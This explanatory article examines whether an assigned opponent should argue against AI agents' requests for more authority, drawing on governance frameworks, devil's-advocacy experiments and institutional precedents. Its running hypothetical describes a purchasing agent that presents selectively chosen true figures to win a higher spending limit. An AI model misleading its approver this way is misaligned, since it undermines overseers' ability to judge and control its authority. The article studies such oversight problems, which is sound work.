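# Assigned opponents of requests to give an AI more authority

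## What is an assigned advocate against giving an AI more authority?

An assigned advocate against giving an AI more authority is a person, team or second AI system whose job is to argue against an AI system's request for wider powers. The advocate argues for refusal whatever it believes about the request, and someone else makes the decision. The role exists because the people deciding might otherwise hear only the requesting AI's own case.

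Requests for more authority come from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act through other software. An agent can search a database, send an email or pay a bill, and it can combine many such steps to pursue a goal. The organisation that runs it has to decide which steps to allow. Published advice mostly favours allowing a few at first and adding more as the agent builds a track record, so the organisation has to make this decision repeatedly.

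The *requester* is the AI system that asks for more authority or argues for receiving it. The *approver* is the person or body that grants or refuses the request. The *counter-advocate* is the person, team or AI assigned to argue against the request.

A hypothetical hospital group uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent can place orders of up to $10,000 on its own. For larger orders, it prepares the order and a purchasing manager signs it. Only the purchasing managers can change suppliers. After six months, the agent asks for a $500,000 limit and the right to change suppliers on its own. The group's finance director decides whether to approve the request.

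### Authority, autonomy and capability

An AI's *authority* is what it may do, and its *autonomy* is how far it may do it without a person's approval. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum playbook for companies, makes nearly the same distinction. It treats permissions to read, write, execute, communicate or transact as authority, and autonomy as the degree to which an agent works out its own route to an objective without real-time human direction. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority makes a similar distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which mainly calls authority "action-space".

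The two can come apart. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent that can reach nothing except a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching. It can do very little, and it does it with great autonomy. (Their scale names each level after the user's part in the work, and its "approver" is a user whom the agent needs only when it gets stuck, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises that level. That is a much smaller job than the finance director's.)

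The purchasing agent's request is for both more authority and more autonomy. The agent cannot change suppliers today, so permission to do that would give it more authority. It already prepares large orders, so a higher limit would mostly remove the need for the manager's signature, which would give it more autonomy. People tend to call both changes "more authority", which does little harm as long as the approver notices that there are two things to decide.

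*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues that an agent may be able to do something, and hold the passwords for it, when the current evidence no longer justifies letting it. The paper also defines a way to compare grants, in which A ⪯ B means that grant A is no more permissive than grant B in any respect the organisation controls, so B allows every action that A allows. Some grants can't be ranked this way. For example, a $500,000 limit with the present suppliers and a $10,000 limit with a free choice of suppliers each allow something the other forbids. The agent's full request contains both, so a counter-advocate can oppose one without opposing the other, and the finance director can do more than approve or reject the whole request.

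A grant of authority also doesn't have to be permanent. In Shajari's scheme, an agent's authority is reduced when the conditions behind the evidence change, even if the agent itself has not. For example, a trading agent is limited to making recommendations when a market shock invalidates the assumptions of its tests. Shajari has tried the scheme only in simulated trading, but if surgical gloves ran short, the hospital would also have to ask whether its earlier evidence still applied.

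### How true statements can mislead

Suppose the agent supports its request with three facts. Managers accepted 231 of its 240 large-order drafts (96 percent) without changes. The hospitals paid 7 percent less for gloves, syringes and dressings than in the previous six months. Orders waited three days on average for sign-off.

All of this is true. The order log also shows that only eight of the 240 drafts were for more than $100,000, and that managers changed five of them, so the acceptance rate for orders near the size in question is three in eight. Gloves, syringes and dressings are three of twenty product groups, and across all twenty the hospitals paid 1 percent more. Most orders were signed the same day, and the three-day average includes a month when the main signatory was on leave. The request includes no figures on supplier changes, although managers followed the agent's advice to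 switch six times and two of the new firms delivered late.

This is *one-sided persuasion*, which is influence on an approver who hears only the case that one interested party has selected. The agent need not intend to deceive anybody. Being told to make a good case for the higher limit would be enough, and heads of department write budget requests much the same way. Fact-checking does not help, because each sentence is accurate. General suspicion helps only a little, because although the finance director may well guess that the agent picked its best numbers, an agent with an excellent record and one with a mediocre record could submit the same three facts. The director cannot tell from the request how much to discount them.

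A counter-advocate would sort the log by order size and show the finance director the "three in eight" figure. That would also be selective. If two of the five changed drafts needed only a new delivery address, the requester would have every reason to mention it, since the counter-advocate would have none. The approver gets two partial cases, and the hope is that each side supplies what the other leaves out.

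### Devil's advocate, red team and rival AI

The role comes in three forms. A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to oppose a proposal, whether or not they believe the objections. At the hospital group, this could be a purchasing manager who would privately be glad to sign fewer orders. If the manager really thought the higher limit was dangerous, psychologists would call the opposition *authentic dissent*, because the manager believes the view being argued.

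A *red team* is a group assigned to find out how a plan or system fails, usually by testing as well as argument. It might copy the purchasing system, plant a quote from a fake supplier offering a 20 percent discount, and watch whether the agent switches to that supplier. If it does, the approver has evidence of an actual failure, which is harder to dismiss than an opinion. The red team becomes a counter-advocate once it has to present its findings as the case against the request.

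A *rival AI* is a second AI system instructed to argue for refusal. It can read every order in the log within minutes and respond as fast as the requester. But it may be weaker than the requester, or a copy of the same model with the same blind spots. The relevant *capability gap* is between the requester and the counter-advocate.

A neutral reviewer may decide for or against the request, so an objection from one is itself evidence. The devil's advocate and the rival AI would have objected whatever the log showed, so the finance director can learn from their reasons but not from the fact that they object. A red team looks for the worst orders, whereas a neutral tester would try ordinary orders in their usual proportions, so the red team's failure count is a poor guide to how often the agent fails in normal use.

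Unlike an auditor with a veto, who can block a request without convincing anybody, a counter-advocate of any form can only present arguments and evidence, and the approver can still grant the request. Giving the counter-advocate a veto would defeat the purpose, since a party instructed to oppose every request would block every request. The role is one-sided because the requester already makes the case for granting, and because wrongly granting a request may do more harm than wrongly refusing one.

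Researchers have studied a similar arrangement called *debate*, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a *judge*, who then decides. The judge is a human or another model and stands in for the approver. Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues one side and the judge may question it but hears no opponent. A finance director who hears only the purchasing agent is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

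### How organisations grade AI authority in 2026

Several bodies have published schemes that grade what an AI agent may do. These schemes are advice, and they do not show how many organisations follow them or how approvers handle requests.

The most detailed set of authority levels is in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group for computer security. The framework's four levels are named after office jobs, and several of its examples come from purchasing. The Alliance still used the same levels in June, in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

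| Level | What people do | Purchasing example | Hurdles before promotion to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Oversee an agent that only reads and reports | None | Starting level |
| Junior | Approve every action | Preparing purchase orders | Two weeks as Intern; technical and business owners approve |
| Senior | Receive a notice after each action | Reordering inventory | Four weeks as Junior; accuracy above 95 percent; a penetration test; the security team approves as well |
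| Principal | Keep strategic oversight only | Optimising a complex supply chain | Eight weeks as Senior; accuracy above 99 percent; adversarial testing; a risk committee approves as well |

The hospital's agent is a Senior for orders below $10,000 and a Junior for orders above that. Its 96 percent acceptance rate would meet the accuracy requirement for Senior, because that requirement does not separate large orders from small ones. The ladder also does not set a Senior agent's transaction limits, so the organisation has to choose them.

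A high acceptance rate is also weak evidence because it can be read in two ways. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent rose from Intern to Junior, and counts it as a success that staff then approved more than 95 percent of its recommendations unchanged. IMDA treats the same kind of number as a possible warning, since people who rarely reject or change what an agent proposes may have stopped checking. An agent requesting a higher limit will offer only the favorable reading.

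In the World Economic Forum's scheme, a named person, the accountable risk owner, must approve any expansion of an agent's authority, and can do so only with new evaluation evidence and fresh sign-offs. The Forum acknowledges that people may struggle to judge an agent's actions when these become too complex for them. Its remedies include rotating the approvers and giving them practice cases with known answers. It also lists "attempts to influence what human supervisors see" among the warning signs that call for immediate containment. A selective but truthful request doesn't clearly fit that description, because the organisation using the agent has a procedure for receiving such requests.

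IMDA grades human involvement in four steps, from a person who reviews every action to a person who only observes. At the third step, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount, which is the hospital's present arrangement. One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, an automation company that scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request. The agent handles password resets, needs an engineer's approval for repairs of moderate risk, and may not change permissions. IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. That is sensible for tired approvers, but it lets whoever writes the summary choose what to leave out.

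In the FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky proposes three levels of authority for AI in US federal agencies (advisory, bounded and consequential). An agency would need an independent evaluation of a system's capability and security before granting it the top level. Each system would also have a statement of what it can access and what it can do without human approval.

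The Alliance's five promotion gates, the Forum's sign-offs and Tsipursky's ladder all require tests, records and approvals, but none of them requires anyone to argue against giving the AI more authority. IMDA lists training, domain expertise, audits of the approvers and automated monitoring as ways to keep human approval effective. The Alliance's adversarial testing comes closest to an assigned opponent, but its ladder requires this only for promotion to Principal, and it tests the agent without contesting the request. The independent evaluator Tsipursky wants would be a neutral reviewer.

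Adding a counter-advocate to any of these schemes would be easy in principle, but two difficulties could keep it from improving decisions. The first is that decision-makers may not believe an assigned opponent. The finance director knows that the devil's advocate would also have objected to a limit of $20,000, and may treat "three in eight" as the kind of figure such a person will always find.

The other difficulty is that the AI making the request may outargue its opponent. It may know the order log better, answer faster and write more persuasively; experiments have measured how persuasive AI systems can be. A finance director who sees it rebut every objection could end up more confident in the $500,000 limit than if nobody had objected.

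## Does assigning someone to disagree improve group decisions?

A group often makes a better decision with an assigned opponent than with no opposition. An assigned opponent seems to help less than a colleague who really holds the opposing view, and in one experiment the role led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. Researchers in management and social psychology have run such experiments since the 1970s, often with students and invented problems. The classic experiments did not involve AI, but they are the best evidence on whether a finance director would think harder after hearing from someone assigned to object.

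### Devil's advocacy in planning meetings

Management researchers have mostly compared three ways of running a planning meeting. In *consensus*, the members discuss the problem until they agree. In *devil's advocacy*, half of the group drafts a proposal and the other half looks for weaknesses in every part of it. In *dialectical inquiry*, the second half drafts an opposing plan, and the two halves debate both plans and the assumptions behind them. A devil's advocate would attack the purchasing agent's request for a $500,000 limit. Someone using dialectical inquiry would also propose an alternative, such as a $50,000 limit with the current suppliers.

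Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus, and found that groups using either form of conflict made better recommendations than the consensus groups. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) looked for the reason by comparing each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. The group's recommendations and assumptions were significantly better than that average with devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, but not with consensus. Attacking the proposal seems to have drawn out abilities that ordinary discussion left unused.

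Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments, points the same way. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as showing that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. This finding about individuals is relevant here because the finance director decides alone.

Many of these experiments used the *expert approach* as a baseline instead of consensus. A specialist analyses the problem and submits a proposal, and the decision-maker works from that. In an early example, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants drew up strategies for a company. Some received only the expert treatment and others the devil's advocate or dialectical version, in writing or on videotape. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated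 group decision*, conclude from the earlier research that both conflict techniques improve on the expert approach.

In this literature, a decision-maker who hears only a staff expert is probably the closest match to a finance director who reads an AI agent's request and hears nobody else. The match is imperfect because the expert may have no stake in the answer, while the agent is asking for something for itself. But for an organisation that has no opponent now and is considering whether to appoint one, the right comparison is between a decision-maker who hears only the expert and one who also hears an assigned opponent.

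Some later work favoured dialectical inquiry over devil's advocacy. *The Boundaries Extended (1991)* moved the three-way comparison from a written case to a computerised business game played by final-year business students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry, which requires a counter-plan, led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus. Players were also more satisfied with it, contrary to earlier experiments. This is a modest reason for a counter-advocate to propose a smaller grant of authority as well as argue against the larger one.

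The gains can also be small. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins describes an experiment by Janet Sniezek in which groups of five undergraduates forecast a campus shop's sales for the next month. Some groups had to think of every reason why sales might be higher or lower than their average estimate, which reduced their forecasting error by 1.3 percent. Groups that talked until they agreed reduced it by 0.8 percent, and groups that picked their best forecaster and submitted that person's figure reduced it by 7.5 percent. No one was assigned to disagree, so the experiment tests looking for counter-arguments more than it tests the role of an assigned opponent.

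Doubts about the methods arose early. Several experiments had people learn to predict an outcome from unreliable cues, a task quite different from judging a proposal. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also found signs that the order in which participants received the material affected the results, and questioned how earlier researchers had implemented the two techniques.

### Role-players and real dissenters

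Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that a group could get the benefits of dissent by having someone act it out. She and three graduate students began testing this in 1998 and published the results in 2001. Her account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes four people at a table, separated by partitions and communicating only by computer. They had to agree on one of eight ranges of compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, from up to $75,000 to more than $525,000. Everyone favoured less than $150,000.

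The researchers had written the messages on the screens in advance. Each participant saw that two of the others agreed with her. In one version, the remaining person, B, agreed as well. In another, B argued for a high award and appeared to mean it. In the last, B made the same arguments word for word, but as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers sorted the thoughts by which side they favoured and by whether they were the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read.

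People who faced the authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who faced the devil's advocate read the same arguments for a high award, but had more thoughts in support of their original position, a low award. Psychologists call this *bolstering*.

Nemeth concludes that appointing a devil's advocate appears to do the reverse of what its users intend. That goes a little further than the comparison she describes between a devil's advocate and an authentic dissenter. A devil's advocate might cause more bolstering than a sincere dissenter would and still leave people with a more balanced view than if everyone had agreed. An organisation deciding whether to appoint a counter-advocate mainly needs to know how having one compares with having no dissent.

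An obvious fix is to appoint someone who believes the objections and tell the group so. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Participants discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed comments from a script. The accomplice was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The group didn't know the first advocate's real opinion, but knew that the second disagreed with the script and the third agreed with it. Afterwards, the participants suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could.

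Participants who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the three devil's advocates. Results did not differ among the three advocates on any measure, even though one was known to believe everything she argued. She differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the part.

Nemeth's experiment casts doubt on the common advice to choose a devil's advocate who believes the case. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues that devil's advocacy will work only if the dissenter means it, because a role-player gains little by pressing an unpopular case and often doesn't press it hard. In the experiment, the sincere advocate and the authentic dissenter used the same script and so pressed equally hard, but the advocate's sincerity made no difference. In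 Spirituality & Health, Nemeth argues that listeners treat a role-player differently because they cannot persuade one to change position. If so, the hospital group would gain little credibility by choosing a purchasing manager who privately fears the higher limit. It might still get better objections, because advocates outside the laboratory write their own objections.

The authentic dissenter in this experiment was an accomplice too, so the participants were responding to an appearance of sincerity. An organisation could in principle get the same effect by hiding that it had appointed the opponent. That would deceive its own approver, who would probably notice by the third or fourth request.

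Independent replications of the two experiments are hard to find, and some psychologists do not consider the question settled in Nemeth's favour. In their conference abstract *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) assume that devil's advocacy improves group decisions and develop a questionnaire about who takes up the role.

### Groups that already disagree

Nemeth's participants began in agreement with most of their group, and agreement itself affects which information groups seek. In three experiments published in 2000, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues found that the more members of a group had picked the same option beforehand, the more strongly the group preferred to see information supporting that option before deciding. The same was true of managers. Members of agreeing groups were more committed and more confident, which accounted for their stronger preference.

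Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, then tested two remedies on 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. In each group of three, either everyone favoured the same option or one member favoured another, and some of the groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent the one-sided search for information. Confidence was again an important part of the explanation. Presumably a colleague who actually disagrees makes people less sure of themselves than one who is following instructions, so they look for evidence on both sides.

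Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation fell in groups whose members had disagreed at the start and which also used a devil's advocate, perhaps because the procedure made it easier for a member who already had doubts to voice them. An organisation is in a similar position if it has raised an agent's limit twice, seen late deliveries both times, and now faces a third request. If one of its purchasing managers is uneasy, an official opponent might make it easier for that manager to speak up.

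None of these results shows whether the groups decided correctly. Testing that requires a problem with a right answer, and *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used one. An airline has to choose one of four pilots, and there are ten facts about each. Candidate C has seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others has four good and six bad, so nearly everyone who sees all forty facts picks C. The researchers divided the facts among three people. Each person saw four good points and two bad ones for A, B and D, but three of each for C. Every fact was true, but each person's selection pointed to the wrong pilot, much as the purchasing agent's three facts pointed to a higher limit.

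The student participants first stated their own preferences. The researchers then used those preferences to form groups, so any disagreement was real. Each group had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Group of three | Groups that chose the best pilot | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 | 7 percent |
| Members disagree, and nobody prefers the best pilot | 12 of 46 | 26 percent |
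| Members disagree, and one prefers the best pilot | 26 of 42 | 62 percent |
| Every member has all the facts | 19 of 19 | 100 percent |

Disagreement helped even when everyone in the group was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. One of the agreeing groups chose its pilot without mentioning any facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that disagreement worked mainly by getting people to talk about candidate C, whom they would otherwise have ignored.

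The improvement from 7 to 26 percent rests on a few successful groups and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Earlier experiments with this kind of problem give weaker evidence that disagreement alone helps. In the first, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, 12 percent of the groups designed to disagree found the right answer, against 24 percent of those designed to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect the design was at fault, because at most 15 of the 57 groups had the mix of opinions the researchers intended. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others, groups that agreed were never right, and groups with a lone dissenter were right 5 percent of the time. Groups whose three members all preferred different options were right half the time, but one member of each such group already preferred the right option, because there were only three.

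Giving every member all the facts worked better than any kind of disagreement, and this was practical because there were only forty facts. A finance director can't read six months of orders, so somebody has to choose which ones the director sees. The argument for a counter-advocate is that the requester should not be the only person choosing.

### Why the findings differ

The favourable experiments and Nemeth's contradict each other less than they seem to, because a devil's advocate can be better than leaving an expert unopposed and still be worse than a sincere dissenter. An organisation can't count on a sincere dissenter every time an agent asks for more authority, especially if the agent has done well and saves everyone work, so its only choice may be between an appointed opponent and none.

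The studies also measured different things. The planning researchers judged the quality of recommendations and assumptions, whereas Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better ones. When someone reviews an authority request, noticing that managers changed five of the eight largest orders is more useful than producing a long list of ideas. An approver could have fewer original thoughts after hearing a devil's advocate and still notice those changes.

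The critics also did different amounts of work. In the planning meetings, half of the group went through the whole proposal looking for faults. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit may have come from structuring the discussion rather than from dissent, in which case a good checklist might achieve part of it. Nemeth's devil's advocate was one person typing from a script, who could not respond to what the participants wrote. The script was needed to hold the arguments constant and isolate the effect of the role, but it also prevented the advocate from doing most of what a well-prepared opponent could do.

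Nemeth thinks preparation matters. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After the firm researches a stock and decides to buy it, it requires a memo arguing that the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write, and the writer has to answer questions about it. Nemeth contrasts this with playing devil's advocate in a ten-minute chat. She calls the memo a clone of authentic dissent and "about as close as you could get" without an actual dissenter.

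This example from practice has no comparison group and no figures on whether the memos improved the firm's investments. Nemeth also explains the practice as working by changing the thinking of people who argue against their own decision. If the counter-advocate writes the memo and the finance director only reads it, the person who decides hasn't done the hard thinking. To get the benefit Nemeth describes, the director would have to write a page or two against their own inclination, or at least question the counter-advocate closely. The several days of work matter too. A rival AI could produce the same number of pages in a minute, so their length wouldn't show that anyone had seriously considered refusing.

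### An AI proposer and an undecided approver

People can bolster an opinion only if they already hold one. Nemeth's participants had all settled on a low award before they read B's arguments, and in the planning meetings the critics attacked a proposal that other group members had written. A finance director who has just received the agent's request didn't write it and may not have a view yet, so is probably less inclined to defend it against a devil's advocate. The experiments on information search support this, since the bias was weaker in groups where fewer members had already chosen the same option.

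The director may not stay undecided for long, though. Anyone who reads about a 96 percent acceptance rate and cheaper gloves before hearing an objection has probably started to lean towards approval. A director who championed the agent or raised its limit last year already leans that way when the request arrives. Bolstering therefore becomes more likely with each grant, and also when the counter-advocate speaks after the approver has formed a view.

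A bigger difference is how the facts are revealed. Members of the pilot-selection groups wanted to find the best candidate. The researchers had told them that there was one and that each of them held some unique information, and had offered a chance to win a music voucher for choosing correctly. When the members disagreed, they drew facts out of one another. An AI instructed to make a good case for its own promotion has no such reason to volunteer that two of the new suppliers delivered late, so the counter-advocate needs access to the order log to find this out.

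Evidence of that kind may also avoid the credibility problem, because the director can open the log and count. In Nemeth's experiments, the sincere and the appointed opponent made identical arguments, and none of these studies tested whether people discount a new, checkable fact from an appointed opponent as much as they discount an argument. Sincerity is also an odd quality to look for in a rival AI, although researchers have tested models arguing against their own apparent beliefs and have put AI devil's advocates into human groups.

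The pilot experiment suggests that opponents can help a group even without a special advantage. When only one member preferred the best candidate, 62 percent of groups chose correctly, although that member knew no more than the other two and could not prove the point alone. But that member wasn't at a disadvantage either, since all three were students with a similar share of the facts and unlimited time to talk. In the planning meetings, the proposers and critics also came from the same group. None of these opponents faced a proposer that knew the whole record better than they did and could answer every objection within seconds.

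## How have official opponents fared in real institutions?

Official opponents in churches, courts and governments have sometimes changed a decision, mostly when they could inspect the evidence themselves and somebody had to answer them. Opponents who could only speak did worse. These cases concern sainthood, war and surveillance, and none involves an AI. No institution ran the same decisions with and without its opponent, so the cases show how the role can work or fail, but not how often it does. Unlike the laboratory studies, they include opponents who did the job for years against people with more information or more influence.

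None of the six opponents below could veto a decision. They differed in what they could see, whom they could reach and whether anyone had to respond.

| Opponent | What it could see | Whom it could reach | What followed an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter of the faith, before 1983 | Testimony and the candidate's writings | Cardinals and the pope | The candidate's lawyer replied in writing |
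| Israel's review department | Analysts' assessments and the intelligence behind them | The head of military intelligence and senior decision-makers | No known duty to reply |
| UK special advocate | The secret evidence | The judge | The judge ruled on it |
| US friend of the court | The application and whatever else the court thought relevant | The judge | The judge ruled on it |
| Team B | The CIA's classified intelligence | The CIA's director and analysts | A meeting with the analysts |
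| George Ball | Secret policy papers | The president, at first through others | No duty to reply |

### The Catholic Church's promoter of the faith

The term "devil's advocate" began as a nickname for the promoter of the faith, the official who argued against proposed saints. A campaign to have someone declared a saint, called a *cause*, passes through beatification, which permits local veneration, and then canonisation, which extends it to the whole Church. From 1631, no step in a cause was valid unless the promoter or a deputy was present. The promoter wrote down every objection he could find, even slight ones, and the candidate's lawyer had to reply in writing. The cardinals considered both, and the pope decided.

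This arrangement partly avoided the credibility problem. Everyone knew the promoter would have objected to any candidate, but if he pointed out that a candidate had quarrelled with her bishop, the lawyer still had to explain the quarrel, and the cardinals could judge the explanation regardless of what the promoter privately thought.

John Paul II replaced the adversarial process with an inquiry on 25 January 1983, in his constitution *Divinus perfectionis magister*. An official called a relator now supervises a historical study of the candidate, which is supposed to cover the difficulties as well as the merits. The promoter of the faith, known as the devil's advocate, kept his title, although people often say the pope abolished the post. The promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians who assess the study, and votes with them.

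Canonisations then rose sharply. Paul VI canonised 84 people in his 15 years as pope, and John Paul II canonised 482 in a little over 26, about three times as many a year. A few large groups of martyrs make up most of both totals. Three groups, from Korea, Vietnam and China, account for 340 of John Paul's 482, and two groups, from Uganda and from England and Wales, account for 62 of Paul's 84. But the rate still more than triples without these five groups, so they don't explain the rise.

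The increase in approvals doesn't prove that the promoter had been holding candidates back, because the Church also shortened the waiting period after a candidate's death, gave local bishops more of the work and came to require fewer miracles. John Paul also wanted saints from more countries and more walks of life. An approver who wants to say yes more often may weaken the opponent and also approve more cases, without the first causing the second. Nor can we tell from the totals whether the extra approvals were mistakes, because nobody has an independent test of who is a saint. A hospital group that dropped its counter-advocate and then granted more of its purchasing agent's requests would have the same difficulty at first, although late deliveries would eventually give it some evidence.

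### Israel's review department

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons, and had explained away signs to the contrary. After the official inquiry into the failure, military intelligence set up a review department to argue against its own analysts. The department is often known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that roughly means "the opposite is more likely".

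Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, described the department in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. It employed experienced officers whom the analysts respected. These officers criticised the analysts' work, wrote papers defending contrary assessments, and examined dangerous developments that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and to the main decision-makers. On paper, this is a very good version of the role, because capable people had full access and no superior could stop their memos.

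When Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, the prevailing view was that Israel had deterred it. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the department had warned in the preceding weeks that this view might be wrong, though the reports do not suggest that he knew the date or the plan. These reports should carry limited weight, since accounts of who warned whom tend to come from people with an interest in who is blamed.

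If the reports are right, the warnings reached people who could have acted on them but carried on as before. Kuperwasser says that readers seriously considered the department's memos, but he doesn't mention any rule that they had to answer them. Without such a rule, readers could put a memo aside and proceed, whereas in the Church an unanswered objection held up the cause.

The warnings are also weaker evidence of the department's skill than they look, because a unit that always argues against the consensus will be right whenever the consensus is wrong. Judging whether its warnings deserved more attention would require knowing how often it had raised similar alarms about attacks that never came.

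Sincere dissent did no better in this case. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had already obtained. No one had assigned her to disagree, and a colonel treated the scenario as imaginary.

### Lawyers who argue in secret hearings

Courts have the most detailed rules for an opponent who starts at a disadvantage. The British government sometimes seeks to deport someone because of intelligence it will not show to that person or their lawyers. In 1996, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v United Kingdom* that the existing procedure gave such people too little protection. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating a special commission to hear their appeals and providing for *special advocates*, security-cleared lawyers appointed to represent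 a person's interests in secret hearings that the person cannot attend. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended such hearings to ordinary civil cases.

A special advocate reads the secret evidence, questions the government's witnesses and can argue that the government should disclose more of it. But after reading the evidence, the advocate may not discuss the case without permission with the person whose interests they represent. If the secret file places a man at a meeting in Leeds on 3 March, the advocate can't ask him where he was that day, and he won't know to offer a hospital record that proves he was elsewhere. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled in *AF (No 3)* that the government must tell people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, enough about the case against them to let them instruct the advocate effectively. That protection does not cover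 every kind of secret hearing.

The advocates have been among the system's sharpest critics. In 2011, when the government proposed more secret hearings, a large group of special advocates replied that such hearings were inherently unfair, even with special advocates taking part. They complained, among other things, that they had no practical way to call expert evidence against the government's.

Access can still help. In 2006, a special advocate who happened to be acting in two cases noticed that the government's evidence about a false passport in one contradicted its evidence in the other. Even a skilled advocate could not have found this with only one of the files. At the hospital, the equivalent would be letting the counter-advocate read the agent's earlier requests along with the current one.

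The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may carry out certain surveillance, and it usually hears only from the government. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the court to keep a list of at least five people who can serve as a *friend of the court*, an outside adviser to the judges. The court must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate, and it may appoint one in other cases. A friend of the court can argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology, so the role is less one-sided than a counter-advocate's. The friend does not represent the person under surveillance.

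Friends of the court lost and later won challenges to the FBI's rules for the same surveillance programme. The programme collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and the FBI searches the results for information about Americans. In 2015, Amy Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor serving as friend of the court, argued that the FBI's rules for these searches protected privacy too little. The judge disagreed and approved the rules, though he ordered the government to report certain searches. In 2018, friends of the court challenged the FBI's rules again, and the court found them inadequate. An appeal court agreed in 2019, and the FBI changed the rules. Between the 2015 and 2018 rulings, Congress had passed a law requiring records of searches about Americans, and the government had reported cases in which FBI staff searched improperly. The friends of the court could now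 point to a specific legal duty and actual incidents, which probably mattered more than any improvement in their advocacy.

The court's best-known failure involved the facts in applications that nobody was there to oppose. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the court approved four applications for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2019 that the applications contained at least 17 significant errors or omissions. One omission was that Page had earlier given another US agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The omissions closely resemble those in the purchasing agent's selective request, but some of the FBI's statements were also wrong.

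A friend of the court might not have helped, because the friend normally sees the application and other material the court considers relevant, not the FBI's full case file. The inspector general's staff found the omissions by going through that file and interviewing the people involved. Since Congress changed the rules in April 2024, the court normally appoints a friend when it reviews the foreign surveillance programme's procedures. The court still decides whether a friend is appropriate, and it doesn't automatically appoint one for an ordinary application that contains misleading facts.

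### Team B and the opponent who is wrong

In 1976, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed three panels of outside experts to write their own assessments of Soviet military power, using the classified intelligence available to the agency's analysts. The best known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategic objectives, and "Team B" now usually refers to it. The organisers chose its members because they took a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. The members therefore sincerely disagreed with the position they were officially assigned to challenge, and they had access to classified intelligence that other opponents lacked.

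Some of Team B's conclusions were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. The panel also looked for evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound. It found none but suggested that the navy might already have deployed such a system, and by that reasoning no finding could have reassured the panel.

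Team B was also the stronger side in person. When the two groups met that November, the CIA sent fairly junior analysts to face some of the most experienced defence debaters in Washington, and one CIA official later compared it to a high-school team playing professionals. Team B won the meeting, but that did not make it right about the bombers. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also exaggerated the pace of Soviet modernisation, so Team B had been pushing in the direction in which they already erred.

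A counter-advocate with full access and real conviction can therefore still mislead an approver, and making it more persuasive can make this worse. The finance director would need to check its claims about the order log as carefully as the agent's. It would also help to ask the counter-advocate beforehand what evidence would count in the agent's favour.

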